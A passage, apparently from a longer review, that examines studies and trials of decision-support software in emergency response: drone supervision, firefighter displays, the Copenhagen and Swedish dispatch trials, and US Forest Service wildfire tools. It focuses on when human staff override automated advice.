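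A recommendation can also help by alerting someone to a problem. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues describe a NASA simulation in which ten certified drone pilots each supervised four drones mapping a wildfire. In some runs one drone's battery drained unusually fast, and in others the weather changed and visibility fell for all four. Half the runs included a software assistant that displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and recommended a response when the score reached 50.

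Without the assistant, two of the ten pilots responded to the battery problem and five responded to the weather. With it, all ten responded to both. Nine followed its recommendations, and the tenth acted before it had recommended anything. The researchers reported no significant difference in overall performance, but chance is unlikely to explain the rise from two to ten battery responses among the same pilots.

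The pilots' own ratings showed almost none of this. On a scale with a maximum of 46, they rated their situation awareness at 27.4 on average without the assistant and 27.3 with it, even though most of them had missed a failing battery. People can't rate their awareness of a problem they haven't noticed, so a service that tests new software by asking commanders how aware they felt could miss the software's main benefit or danger.

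The assistant raised the alarm and recommended a response at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. An alarm alone might have been enough, and it would have left the choice of response to the pilot. Half the pilots carried out their first response without previewing it. This did no harm in the simulation, where the scripted advice suited the problem, but it would have been dangerous if the advice had been wrong.

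### Simpler displays for less experienced commanders

New incident commanders may have the most to gain from software, because they have seen fewer fires and recognise fewer patterns. Perry, Wiggins and colleagues (2012), in *Can reduced processing decision support interfaces improve the decision-making*, tested whether simpler displays would help them. Experienced and less experienced commanders chose the best place to enter a simulated burning building to rescue a victim.

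The study used three displays, which Perry's doctoral thesis, *A reduced processing approach to decision support for improving the decisions*, calls analytical, quasianalytical and intuitive. The analytical display required the user to process the most information and the intuitive display the least. The researchers first identified the features that expert commanders use, then built the displays around them.

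With the simpler displays, the less experienced commanders looked at about as much information as the experts, returned to it about as often and searched in a similar pattern. But their choices were still less accurate than the experts', whichever display they used. An earlier paper by the same team, *Reduced processing decision support for competent firefighters* (Perry, Wiggins and colleagues, 2009), found that reducing the information to process made decisions faster without closing the gap in accuracy. The experienced commanders seemed to be picking out more relevant features. If a display only speeds up inexperienced commanders, they may give wrong orders sooner.

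The team then tried directing novices' attention in *The application of reduced-processing decision support systems* (Perry, Wiggins and colleagues, 2013). The novices made command decisions with different amounts of information, different degrees of control over it, and with or without training. They became more accurate only when the display limited them to the most critical cues. Training didn't improve their accuracy without that restriction, though Perry's thesis also attributes some of the improvement to feedback during training.

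These results suggest that descriptive software can limit a commander's discretion. A display that shows only critical cues recommends nothing, so it belongs on the lowest rung of the ladder. But its designers choose which facts to show, and the commander can't object on the basis of a fact the display omits. For a novice at a typical house fire, the benefits of such a display may outweigh this limitation. At the invented wildfire, a display that omitted the nursing home could mislead a commander as badly as a wrong recommendation.

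New officers could start on a restricted display and get access to the rest as they gain experience. The 2013 experiment used novices, so it doesn't show whether experienced commanders would do better or worse with the restricted display.

### Monitoring a crew in virtual reality

More information can also burden a commander. Koenczoel, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Firefighters’ Individual Physical State in Enhanced Automated Respiratory Protection Monitoring*, recruited 63 active incident commanders from professional and volunteer fire departments and analysed results from 60. In virtual reality, each commander drove to a basement fire, learned that someone was missing, and sent in a crew wearing breathing apparatus.

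When the crew went in, a control board appeared, based on one widely used in Austria. It showed how long each firefighter had been inside and the pressure in their air cylinder, from which the commander could estimate the time remaining. The researchers randomly assigned commanders to either this manual board or an extended automated version, which added a coloured bar showing each firefighter's physical strain. In real use, the strain data would come from a heart monitor.

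The incidents also differed in what happened next. In the moderately complex incident, the crew found the missing person and brought them out. In the highly complex one, the crew sent a Mayday call after an accident and lost radio contact, then got out by themselves. Afterwards, commanders rated how demanding the incident had been on a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

On average, the extended board did not change commanders' mental load, because it lowered the load in the incident where the rescue went smoothly and raised it in the one where the crew was in trouble. With the manual board, the load was similar in both incidents. The interaction between board and incident was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but its size is uncertain because only 60 people were divided among four conditions.

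A higher load isn't necessarily bad. The extended board showed the condition of the people who had called for help, so commanders may have worked harder because they had useful information to act on. Those with the manual board reported about the same load during a Mayday as during a smooth rescue, which could mean that they coped well or that they knew less about the danger. The paper doesn't show which explanation is right, because it reports only how demanding the commanders found the incident, not how quickly or how well they responded. The commanders were using the extended board for the first time, and practice might reduce the extra load.

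Even so, the result should worry designers, since a commander needs help most when a crew is in trouble. *From 911 to Hospital* cites an earlier simulation in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed steps but communicated less clearly and remembered less of the case. A commander in that state might still give a familiar order but struggle to read an unfamiliar display or explain an override.

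*Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner et al., 2026), a paper from the same project, argues that officers at the scene make little use of decision-support software partly because its designers assume that commanders analyse information step by step. Much of this software supplies large amounts of data without helping officers interpret the situation quickly.

### The AI that beat humans by 39 per cent

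The Watchers' *Structured AI beats humans in disaster decision-making by 39%* reported a Cranfield University paper in the journal Scientific Reports. The headline suggests that an AI competed against the people who manage disasters and won.

The human participants in *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) were 61 people who answered questions on a website. Nineteen had been victims of disasters, 30 had volunteered in them, and only 12 were "stakeholders", the paper's term for people involved in rescue or relief operations. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and social media, partly by searching for disaster hashtags. The paper doesn't say that any of them had commanded an emergency response.

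Participants labeled messages and images in scenarios of five steps each. They judged whether a tweet and its picture were informative, what kind of humanitarian issue they concerned, and how severe the damage was, and then assessed damage in a satellite image and a drone image. They did not have to send out crews, divide up scarce resources or order evacuations. They could give up one point for more data, but this gave them a different example, whereas a commander asking about a building would want more information about that same building.

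The AI chose the right label 88 per cent of the time, while the three groups of people averaged between 61 and 66 per cent. The 39 per cent in the headline is the relative difference, and the absolute gap was about 25 percentage points. The AI's models had also trained on thousands of examples with the same kinds of labels as the test, which gave them an advantage unrelated to disasters. Those labels treated minor damage inconsistently. The researchers had merged it into "little or no damage" for the tweets, "major damage" for the satellite images and "no damage" for the drone images. A person who correctly saw minor damage in all three would have needed to give different answers to score full marks.

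Most of the AI's lead came from recognising images and text. A simple program that always chose the label its classifiers rated most likely was right 82 per cent of the time, so the "structured" decision-making added about six points. The paper also reports a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with its average score of 1.4.

Dcruz and colleagues also gave the human participants no AI advice, so the study can't show whether people would have followed it or when they should have overridden it. Its results are more relevant to a control room sorting thousands of public messages and photographs after an earthquake. Software may well do that job better than tired volunteers, but a proper test would compare it with trained staff who had learned the same labels.

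## Randomised trials in ambulance dispatch centres

Two randomised trials, one in Copenhagen and one in central Sweden, have tested what people do with automated advice when a real caller is on the line, which simulations can't show. In both, software gave advice in some cases and not in others, and staff could ignore it. The staff were dispatchers and nurses in control rooms, so the results apply to incident commanders only by analogy. But the researchers could compare the advice with what was actually wrong with the patients.

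### An alert during the call

When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from a bystander's description and tell the bystander to start chest compressions. The chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth with each minute without resuscitation. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier review in which dispatchers recognised 79 per cent of cardiac arrests, with a range from 46 to 98 per cent. A common obstacle is agonal breathing, the gasping that can continue after the heart stops. Callers often describe it as snoring or weak breathing, and dispatchers may take it for normal breathing.

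*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that monitored calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service in 2018 and 2019. The model transcribed each call and used the words so far to estimate, every second, the probability that the call concerned a cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a set threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen.

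*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), which two of the trial's investigators helped write, describes how the service introduced the model. The dispatchers were about 65 nurses and paramedics, each of whom handled only 10 to 20 cardiac arrests a year. They received training at staff meetings and had a month to get used to the alerts before the trial began. When an alert appeared, they were supposed to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. They could then disregard the alert, or accept it and send the full cardiac arrest response of an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board.

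The researchers randomly chose whether dispatchers saw the alert on each flagged call. After excluding false alerts and some other calls, such as those where resuscitation had already begun, they analysed 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1 per cent) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) without it. The difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). By a standard calculation from these counts, the alert's true effect on recognition could plausibly range from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 6.8.

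The alert didn't help dispatchers recognise an arrest faster either. They took an average of 1.7 minutes in both groups. They gave instructions for chest compressions in 65 per cent of calls with the alert and 62 per cent without it, which was also not a significant difference.

The trial included only calls that the model had flagged, so it can't show whether dispatchers relied on the absence of an alert and overlooked arrests that the model had missed. The flagged arrests were also easier than usual for people to recognise. Dispatchers in the control group recognised 90.5 per cent of them, whereas dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent of arrests across all the calls the model processed. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but the control group missed only 9.5 per cent of arrests, so recognition could not have improved that much even if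 dispatchers had obeyed every alert.

### Why most alerts were false

The model recognised 85.0 per cent of all cardiac arrests, more than the dispatchers did, and wrongly flagged only 2.6 per cent of other calls. Its precision, the share of its alerts that were correct, was still only 17.8 per cent, because cardiac arrests accounted for just 1,110 of the 169,049 calls it processed, or about 66 in every 10,000.

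| In every 10,000 calls | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised, out of 66 | 56 | 51 |
| Other calls mistaken for arrests, out of 9,934 | 258 | 40 |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 18% | 56% |

There were nearly 10,000 ordinary calls and only 66 cardiac arrests, so a model that mistakes even a small share of ordinary calls for arrests can produce far more false alerts than correct ones. If the model had made this mistake on only 0.4 per cent of ordinary calls, as the dispatchers did, about 58 per cent of its alerts would have been correct.

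Many false alerts were understandable. In *When the machine is wrong*, Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) found that callers had reported an unconscious patient in 28 per cent of false alerts. Another 13 per cent concerned people who already showed irreversible signs of death. A dispatcher who hears that a body is cold and stiff has good reason to ignore the alert. They also found that the arrests the model missed often involved misleading symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers, which also make arrests hard for people to recognise.

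### What full compliance would have done

Blomberg and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had followed every alert, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more full responses to people who were not in cardiac arrest. That is about 28 unnecessary responses for each additional arrest recognised.

Of those 54 arrests, 32 were in the control group, where dispatchers never saw the alert. Dispatchers missed only 22 with the alert on the screen. Zicari and colleagues also report that some patients collapsed only later, so some of the 54 arrests may have been impossible to recognise during the call.

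The precision of 17.8 per cent includes alerts that dispatchers agreed with. If the 54 arrests that dispatchers missed and the 1,519 false alerts that did not lead to a full response count as disagreements, dispatchers were right in 1,519 of 1,573, or 97 per cent. By this count, the model was wrong in nearly all the cases where they disagreed, although it was better than dispatchers at finding arrests overall.

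With r at 0.97 in the override rule, and ignoring any delay, compulsory compliance would be worthwhile only if missing an arrest did more than 28 times as much harm as sending an unnecessary full response. It might, because a patient can die if an arrest is missed, while most unnecessary responses only occupy a crew for a while. The 1,519 extra responses would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by just 2.7 per cent, which a city with spare ambulances might accept.

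But recognising an arrest doesn't guarantee that the patient survives. If recognition saved one in 20 of the 54 patients (a rate invented for illustration), there would be about 560 unnecessary full responses for each life saved. Some of those could delay help for another patient in danger. The trial didn't measure survival. Zicari and colleagues say that would have required either several dispatch centres or about eight years. Without survival data, it isn't clear that the dispatchers were wrong to be cautious.

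Zicari and colleagues also raise the case for making dispatchers obey the model's alerts. Because the model finds more cardiac arrests than people do, they expect more deaths if dispatchers can ignore them. This is true for patients in cardiac arrest, but it leaves out the patients who would wait while crews answered false alerts. Elsewhere in the assessment, they acknowledge that false alerts can harm others in this way.

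As a sensible compromise, a service could require dispatchers to ask again whether the patient is breathing, but leave the decision to them. Asking takes a few seconds and ties up no ambulances. The Copenhagen protocol already worked much like this, but the published results don't include how often dispatchers repeated the questions after an alert.

### Explanations for the Copenhagen result

Several papers offer possible reasons why the alert made so little difference. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) suggest that dispatchers may not have trusted the model because it produced many false alarms. The model also showed neither its confidence level nor the words that had triggered the alert, so dispatchers couldn't easily judge whether to believe it. Zicari and colleagues add another possible reason, alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention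 to a warning that is usually wrong.

These explanations are plausible but untested. Amann and colleagues go further, claiming that dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts, but the trial doesn't show this. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of the arrests when they could see the alert, and nobody can tell from the outcome which of those they would have recognised without it.

Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, suggest both a ceiling effect and a loss of confidence caused by false alarms. Some of them worked for Corti, a Danish company that makes such software, but the trial's figures support a ceiling effect. Dispatchers who already recognise nine in ten flagged arrests have little room to improve. The same alert might help much more in a service that recognises only half its arrests.

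The control group may also have improved during the trial, because the same dispatchers handled both kinds of call and could have learned from the alerts which phrases to listen for when no alert appeared. This would have made the alert look less useful than it was. Ambulance crews had no structured way to tell dispatchers what they had found, so a dispatcher who ignored an alert might never learn whether that was the right decision.

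### Choosing between waiting patients

The Swedish MADLAD trial gave dispatchers advice on a choice they already had to make when ambulances ran short, which was who should get the next one if two or more patients were waiting. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied two dispatch centres, in Uppsala and Västmanland, that served about half a million people. The trial covered only adults whom a nurse had already judged to need an ambulance without lights and sirens. According to the trial's protocol, *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low-Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)* (2021), such patients are often elderly and have non-specific symptoms, so it is hard to tell over the telephone who is sickest.

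The dispatchers used their discretion before the software gave any advice. They left out situations where the patients' locations should decide who got an ambulance first, and those where conditions at the scene mattered more than the medical risk, such as when a patient was outdoors and in danger from the cold, or already had healthcare staff beside them. They also left out calls received more than 30 minutes apart.

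For the remaining situations, the dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button that randomly assigned the situation to one of two groups. In the intervention group, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red for high-confidence comparisons and orange for low-confidence ones. In the control group, the software calculated the scores but didn't show them. In both groups, the dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and could send the ambulance to either patient.

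The software based its scores on the nurses' notes and the answers they had recorded. It estimated how likely each patient was to have an abnormal first assessment by the ambulance crew, to need lights and sirens on the way to hospital, to receive treatment from the crew, and to enter hospital within three days or die within 30 days. It combined the four estimates with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1. The researchers chose these weights so that the score would behave like the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a standard measure of how sick a patient is. A service that cared more about pain or distress would need different weights.

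The trial also used NEWS to judge the dispatcher's choice. The score is calculated from vital signs such as pulse, temperature and consciousness, which ambulance crews normally measured when they arrived. A choice counted as correct if the patient who got the first ambulance had the highest NEWS, or tied for it.

Across 1,245 situations, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3 per cent of the time with the software's advice and 62.5 per cent without it (odds ratio 1.28, 95 per cent interval 1.00 to 1.63). Choosing at random would have been right 55.7 per cent of the time, partly because ties counted as correct. The advice therefore almost doubled the dispatchers' advantage over chance, though it corrected only about one decision in 17.

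This result is fragile. The researchers had planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped early because one of them needed the trial for a doctoral thesis. They estimated some missing vital signs with a method that uses random numbers, and starting it from a different random number could change whether the result was statistically significant.

Dispatchers also seem to have tried to get around the randomisation. The researchers excluded 350 cases, nearly all because the dispatcher had compared the same patients again before sending an ambulance. Of these, 200 had started in the control group, which suggests that some dispatchers tried again when the software gave them no advice. The researchers had written code to keep repeated comparisons in the same group, and the two groups' patients were similar in age and sex, so the repeats may not have distorted the result much. They suggest that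 dispatchers wanted the advice, although they were free to ignore it.

### When the Swedish dispatchers overrode the software

In the MADLAD trial, dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the software scored highest 54.0 per cent of the time in the control group, where the scores were hidden, and 80.9 per cent of the time in the intervention group. The software therefore changed at least a quarter of their decisions.

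Spangler and colleagues estimate that 72.2 per cent of dispatchers' choices would have been correct, instead of 68.3 per cent, if they had followed every mark. All of that difference must come from the 19.1 per cent of situations where dispatchers chose somebody other than the person marked, and there the software's choice would have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

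Showing the mark raised agreement with the software by 26.9 points and accuracy by 5.8. By a similar calculation, accuracy rose by about 22 points among the decisions that the mark changed. The software's advantage was thus about the same whether dispatchers followed it or overrode it, so they don't seem to have overridden it mainly when it was wrong. Most of the bail judges also made decisions worse with their overrides.

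Dispatchers followed the software's recommendations 81.7 per cent of the time when its confidence rating was high and 80.3 per cent when it was low, a difference that could be chance. They either didn't use the colours that showed the rating or didn't believe them. The rating should have helped them choose when to override, because with full compliance 78.5 per cent of high-confidence recommendations would have been correct, against 67.4 per cent of low-confidence ones.

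The researchers also estimated that accuracy would have been 71.8 per cent under a mixed policy, in which dispatchers follow the software when its confidence is high and decide for themselves when it is low. That is only 0.4 points lower than with full compliance. By the same estimate, overrides of high-confidence advice accounted for 3.5 of the 3.9 points by which overrides lowered accuracy.

The researchers made these estimates after seeing the data, and the estimates may exaggerate the harm from overrides. NEWS doesn't measure everything that makes a patient's need for an ambulance urgent. If a nurse sends the ambulance to an old man with a broken hip who is in severe pain, this may count as a mistake in the trial because the other patient had a faster pulse. Crews also took longer to reach the patient who had to wait. If that patient got worse in the meantime, their higher NEWS would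 make the original choice look wrong even if it had been right at the time.

Dispatchers had already removed the cases in which location or conditions at the scene mattered most, so the estimate of 72.2 per cent for "full compliance" doesn't cover them. Full automation, with the software followed in every case, could do much worse.

The advice also appeared to speed up decisions. In an unplanned analysis, the median time from comparing the patients to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the advice and 202 seconds without it. Dispatchers may have resolved their uncertainty sooner or spent less time conferring with the nurses. If they conferred less, those conversations may have become a weaker safeguard in practice, but the paper reports no measure of how thorough they were.

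### Why the trials seem to disagree

The Swedish and Copenhagen trials had similar results, although only the Swedish trial found a statistically significant benefit. Copenhagen's counts give an odds ratio of 1.42, slightly higher than Sweden's, but with a much wider confidence interval.

| | Copenhagen | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| What the software showed | An alert for a possible cardiac arrest | A mark on the patient at highest risk |
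| When it appeared | During the call, without a request | After the dispatcher asked for a comparison |
| Correct without advice | 90.5% | 62.5% |
| Correct with advice | 93.1% | 68.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 1.42 (0.80 to 2.49) | 1.28 (1.00 to 1.63) |
| Result of following wrong advice | An unnecessary full response | A sicker patient waits longer |

The odds ratios measure different things, so they don't show that the Copenhagen alert worked better. The intervals also overlap so much that chance could explain why only one trial reached significance. The trials give little basis for saying that Swedish dispatchers trusted their software and Danish ones did not.

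If the effects do differ, one likely reason is that accepting an alert in Copenhagen could mean sending vehicles that would otherwise have stayed available. In Sweden, the ambulance was going to one of the waiting patients anyway, so following the software required no extra crews, and dispatchers with no strong preference could reasonably accept even weak advice.

The Swedish software also gave a recommendation in response to a question the dispatcher had just asked, whereas the Copenhagen alert appeared while the dispatcher was questioning a frightened caller. Often the dispatcher was already about to recognise the arrest. In the control group, where alerts were hidden, dispatchers recognised the arrest an average of 22 seconds after the software generated one. That delay matters to the patient, but it left little time for an alert to change the dispatcher's mind.

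Finally, the Swedish dispatchers had more room to improve, because without help they did only slightly better than chance. Fire commanders probably face both kinds of decision. A warning that a roof may collapse resembles the Copenhagen alert, because it interrupts other work and could lead to a disruptive withdrawal. Choosing which of two similar streets to evacuate first is closer to the Swedish problem.

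### The state of the field

Few other studies can help settle these questions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched for research published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18 studies, of which only the Copenhagen and Swedish ones were randomised trials. They had some concerns about bias in the Copenhagen trial and rated the risk of bias in the Swedish trial as high.

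Eleven of the studies built a model and tested it on past records. None tested it on independent data from another setting or checked its calibration, meaning whether events given a 20 per cent chance happened about 20 per cent of the time. Without calibration, a service can't safely use a model's probabilities to decide when people may override it.

The models did not always perform better than the staff. In Taiwan, one model identified severe road injuries with 75.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.8 per cent for dispatchers. In Singapore, a model sorted patients by urgency with 60.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.6 per cent for call-centre specialists. It overestimated urgency less often than the specialists did, but underestimated it more often, in 8.1 per cent of cases compared with 6.7 per cent. A service that bound its staff to this model would sort more patients correctly,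 but would also send too little help to more patients.

The review may have missed relevant work because it excluded conference papers and preprints, where much AI research first appears. Most of the software it covers is old by current standards. The Copenhagen model was trained on calls from 2014, and the Swedish one counted words and pairs of words in nurses' notes. Only two of the 18 studies used large language models for their main task, and both relied on invented scenarios or simulated calls. Current AI could plausibly do better than the software in either trial, but no trial in the review tested whether it would improve dispatchers' decisions.

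### Advice that nobody had to follow

Both trials compared optional advice with no advice, so neither can show whether dispatchers would have done better if they had needed a reason, a colleague's agreement or a supervisor's permission to ignore the advice. Lee and colleagues say that dispatchers should keep the final decision and the authority to override AI. There are legal and ethical arguments for this, but neither trial compared it with a stricter rule.

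The estimates for full compliance don't show what would happen if staff had to follow the software, because they assume that staff would do the rest of their work in the same way. In both trials, the software depended on that work. The Copenhagen model used callers' answers to the dispatcher's questions, and its estimate rose if a caller said the patient was unconscious. Dispatchers who had to obey every alert might ask fewer questions, which would give the model less information. The Swedish software also relied on what nurses chose to ask and write down.

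A trial could test this directly. One group of dispatchers might be free to dismiss advice, another might have to record a reason, and a third might need a colleague to agree. The researchers would have to measure delays and harm to other patients as well as accuracy, and record how thoroughly each group questioned callers. The Swedish estimates suggest first trying a rule that requires a colleague's agreement only for overrides of high-confidence advice and leaves dispatchers free to decide the rest.

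## Decision support in use: wildfires and ambulance positioning

In the dispatch trials, cases were randomly assigned to come with or without advice. Random assignment is much harder for a large wildfire, which may burn for weeks under several commanders, so most of the evidence about decision software at wildfires comes from managers describing how they use it. In the US Forest Service, these managers are either line officers, who are responsible for the land, set the objectives for a fire and approve the strategy, or members of incident management teams, which carry out the strategy under an incident commander.

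### Three tools for one fire line

A fire line is a strip that crews clear of vegetation to stop a fire. Researchers have built a descriptive, a predictive and a prescriptive tool to help decide where to put one. They demonstrated all three on the 2018 Ferguson Fire, which burned 39,200 hectares of two national forests and Yosemite National Park in California. Because they did this after the fire, the demonstration shows what the tools produce but not whether they would have helped the people fighting it.

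The descriptive tool compares maps of the fire with records of the crews' work to show where crews built line, whether the fire reached it and, if so, whether it held. Suppose, for illustration, that crews build 100 kilometres of line, the fire reaches 40 of them, and the line holds along 30. The line held along 75 per cent of the length the fire reached, but only 30 per cent of all the line built stopped the fire. A manager might conclude that the lines work well, that crews are building too many of them, or both. Some of the 60 kilometres the fire never reached may still have been a sensible precaution.

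The predictive tool is a map of potential control locations. A machine-learning model compares the edges of past fires with the ground around them, using factors such as likely fire behaviour, the distance to roads and ridges, and how hard it is for crews to work there. It estimates how likely each place is to stop a fire. But the edge of a past fire doesn't show why the fire stopped there, so if rain put out a fire halfway up a slope, the model could rate similar slopes as easier to defend than they are.

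The map also rates places separately, whereas a line around a fire has to hold along its whole length. If a line has five independent sections, each with a 90 per cent chance of holding, the whole line has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵). If the true chance for each section is 80 per cent, the whole line's chance drops to 33 per cent. A modest error in the map's ratings can therefore produce a large error in the estimate for the whole line. In practice, the sections aren't independent, because one change in the wind can threaten several at once.

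The prescriptive tool is an optimiser that combines promising control locations into a strategy. Managers first state how much they care about damage, cost and the safety of firefighters. A simplified example with invented scores shows how much the choice of plan depends on their answers. Each plan gets a score from 0 to 10 on each objective, and lower is better. The first manager gives damage a weight of 0.5, danger to crews 0.3 and cost 0.2. The second gives damage 0.3, danger to crews 0.5 and cost 0.2.

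| Plan | Damage | Danger to crews | Cost | First manager's total | Second manager's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short line close to the fire | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Long line along distant roads | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5.4 | 4.6 |

The optimiser would send the first manager's crews close to the fire and keep the second manager's crews back, although both managers have the same map and forecast. Managers who can set the weights keep much discretion even if they have to follow the result, but they lose that discretion if headquarters sets the weights.

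An optimiser's recommendations depend on how it scores the options as well as on the weights the manager sets. A tree killed a firefighter at the Ferguson Fire, and the corrective action plan recommended examining how strategies account for changes such as widespread tree deaths. An optimiser without data on dead trees would underrate the danger of working among them, no matter how much weight the manager gave to safety.

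### Where the tools stand now

In 2019 the record of fire lines was informing discussions about performance measures and the optimiser was a prototype, but the control-location map was already in wide use. Managers had consulted it during more than two dozen fires in 2017 and 2018, and analysts had produced such maps for over 30 landscapes in the western United States.

The map has since become part of the Forest Service's standard software. It reached many managers through Risk Management Assistance, a programme the agency began in 2016. According to Calkin, O'Connor and colleagues, the aim was to improve strategic decisions on the largest and most complex fires, partly by having managers compare strategies and their chances of success. Teams of experienced officials and analysts travelled to 11 fires in 2017. By 2020 the programme was supporting 66 fires remotely and had a public online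 dashboard.

*The Diffusion of Risk Management Assistance for Wildland Fire Management* (Beeton, Aldworth and colleagues, 2025) lists the dashboard's commonly used tools, including the control-location map, an index of how difficult a fire would be to fight in each place, a map of hazardous dead trees, and estimates of how long it would take to get an injured firefighter to hospital. The optimiser isn't on the list, which suggests that it has not come into routine use as the map has, though some people may still use it.

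In *Innovation to support wildfire risk-based decision-making*, Buettner, Aldworth and colleagues (2025) explain that measurements of how well fire lines perform are available, but teams don't use them during incidents. Instead, teams judge their chances of holding a line from maps, the weather forecast and their own experience.

In October 2026 Inside Climate News reported that no AI system could yet predict a wildfire's movement accurately enough for managers to rely on it. Phinehas Lampman, a former firefighter who now researches the problem, said that most commanders still depend on their experience. His model made good short-term predictions of a fire's speed from drone images, but he tested it on a deliberately lit grassland fire.

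### Why the optimiser only advises

The tools' developers gave three reasons in 2019 for not letting an optimiser direct a response. One was the lack of reliable data on what crews and aircraft achieve. An optimiser needs figures such as how fast a crew builds fireline in dense forest and how often that line holds. If those figures are wrong, it may recommend a plan that is inferior or even impossible.

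They also worried that managers couldn't tell whether a recommendation was good. An optimiser weighs many objectives and constraints, and a manager who sees only the final plan can't easily work out why the optimiser selected it. The last reason was that every fire has unique circumstances, and some of the uncertainty about it may be impossible to remove.

Better records could largely solve the data problem, and a clearer display could help with the second problem. The third would remain, but it also limits the value of commanders' experience.

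The developers did not want managers to rely on intuition instead. They argued that even experts probably perform worse when conditions keep changing and they get no systematic feedback on which tactics worked. They cited research in which fire managers showed biases and varied widely in how much risk they accepted, and other research suggesting that managers sometimes used firefighting resources ineffectively or excessively. Borrowing a phrase from business research, they wanted managers to be "informed skeptics" who could use both analysis and judgement.

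For the near future, they suggested using optimisers to explore trade-offs. These could show the efficient frontier, the set of plans that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. Both plans in the table are on the frontier. A plan that scored 8 for damage, 9 for danger and 6 for cost would not be, because both plans in the table beat it on every objective. A manager could discard it without deciding how much a house is worth relative to a firefighter's safety. This approach removes bad options and leaves the moral judgement to a person, but it depends on the scores being right.

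Getting better data may be harder than building the optimiser. The developers expected that some firefighters would find tracking devices invasive, that decision-makers might fear legal liability, and that managers would need convincing that nobody would use the records to criticise them in hindsight. To improve its recommendations, a service therefore needs the cooperation of the people whose decisions the recommendations may later constrain.

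### Whether the advice changes decisions

The early Risk Management Assistance teams seem to have rarely changed line officers' decisions. For *A Qualitative Study on the US Forest Service's Risk Management Assistance Efforts*, Schultz, Miller and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 line officers whom a team had helped in 2017 or 2018. Most said the team gave them evidence for their decisions, but did not say it led them to decide differently. One called the team "an insurance policy that you're making good decisions".

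Part of the problem was that some teams arrived after the line officer had committed to a strategy, when it was hard to change course, and a few officers felt second-guessed. Late advice is also a problem for fire commanders who decide within a minute, but these officers had hours or days, so having more time to decide doesn't guarantee that advice will arrive before the decision.

The officers still valued the decision support because it let them discuss trade-offs in a structured way and explain their reasoning to colleagues and local partners. One invited county commissioners, tribal representatives and environmental leaders to see the data, and thought this reduced their mistrust. These benefits don't show that the strategy improved, and a confident explanation may make a poor decision harder to reverse.

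Fear of blame also affected the officers' choices. One officer thought that an injury during an aggressive attack would seem an acceptable part of the job. But if somebody got hurt after the officer had pulled crews back to the ridges, the officer said, "that's my fault because I chose to do this other action". When software recommends keeping crews back, an officer with this fear may find it safer to override the advice than to follow it. Whether liability encourages or discourages overrides therefore depends on what people would have done without the software.

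Beeton and colleagues studied the online dashboard that later replaced the travelling teams. They received 94 usable survey responses about 69 fires in the 2021 season and interviewed 14 people about two fires in 2022. The respondents included line officers, analysts and members of incident management teams. They most often used the tools to assess operations and long-term risks, to set objectives and strategy, and to compare courses of action. Just over half used them in their first assessment of the fire. Most found the tools accurate and easy to interpret.

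Whether a team used the dashboard depended heavily on its leaders. One team member said the tools would go unused if the incident commander, the operations chief and the safety officer were sceptical. Others said people under stress fall back on what they know. If consulting the software is optional, commanders may therefore use it least at the most difficult fires, although some managers said unprecedented fires made them look for new tools.

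Managers disagreed about what happens when people ignore the maps. A line officer complained that colleagues rejected the recommended area as too big and relied on local knowledge, and said the result was "yet another indirect line that will either get burned over or never used". But a team member recalled crews succeeding where the maps indicated they would fail, and thought the weather or season was usually the reason.

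The control-location and difficulty maps assume fixed weather conditions and don't update with the forecast. When the weather is hot and dry, as the model assumes, a local expert who rejects the map may be too optimistic. After a cool, damp night, the same expert may have noticed a change that the map leaves out. A service could display the assumed weather beside the map and allow overrides more readily as actual conditions move away from it.

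Some respondents also thought the tools concentrated on immediate dangers and neglected the long-term benefits of letting vegetation burn. Updating the weather data wouldn't fix that, because the software would still lack an objective those managers care about.

### Talking before acting

Since 2022 some teams have used the maps in a series of structured discussions called the Incident Strategic Alignment Process. Participants identify what they most need to protect, choose a strategy, consider the risk to responders, and estimate the chance of success. Buettner and colleagues observed this process at three fires or groups of fires in 2023 and interviewed 30 people.

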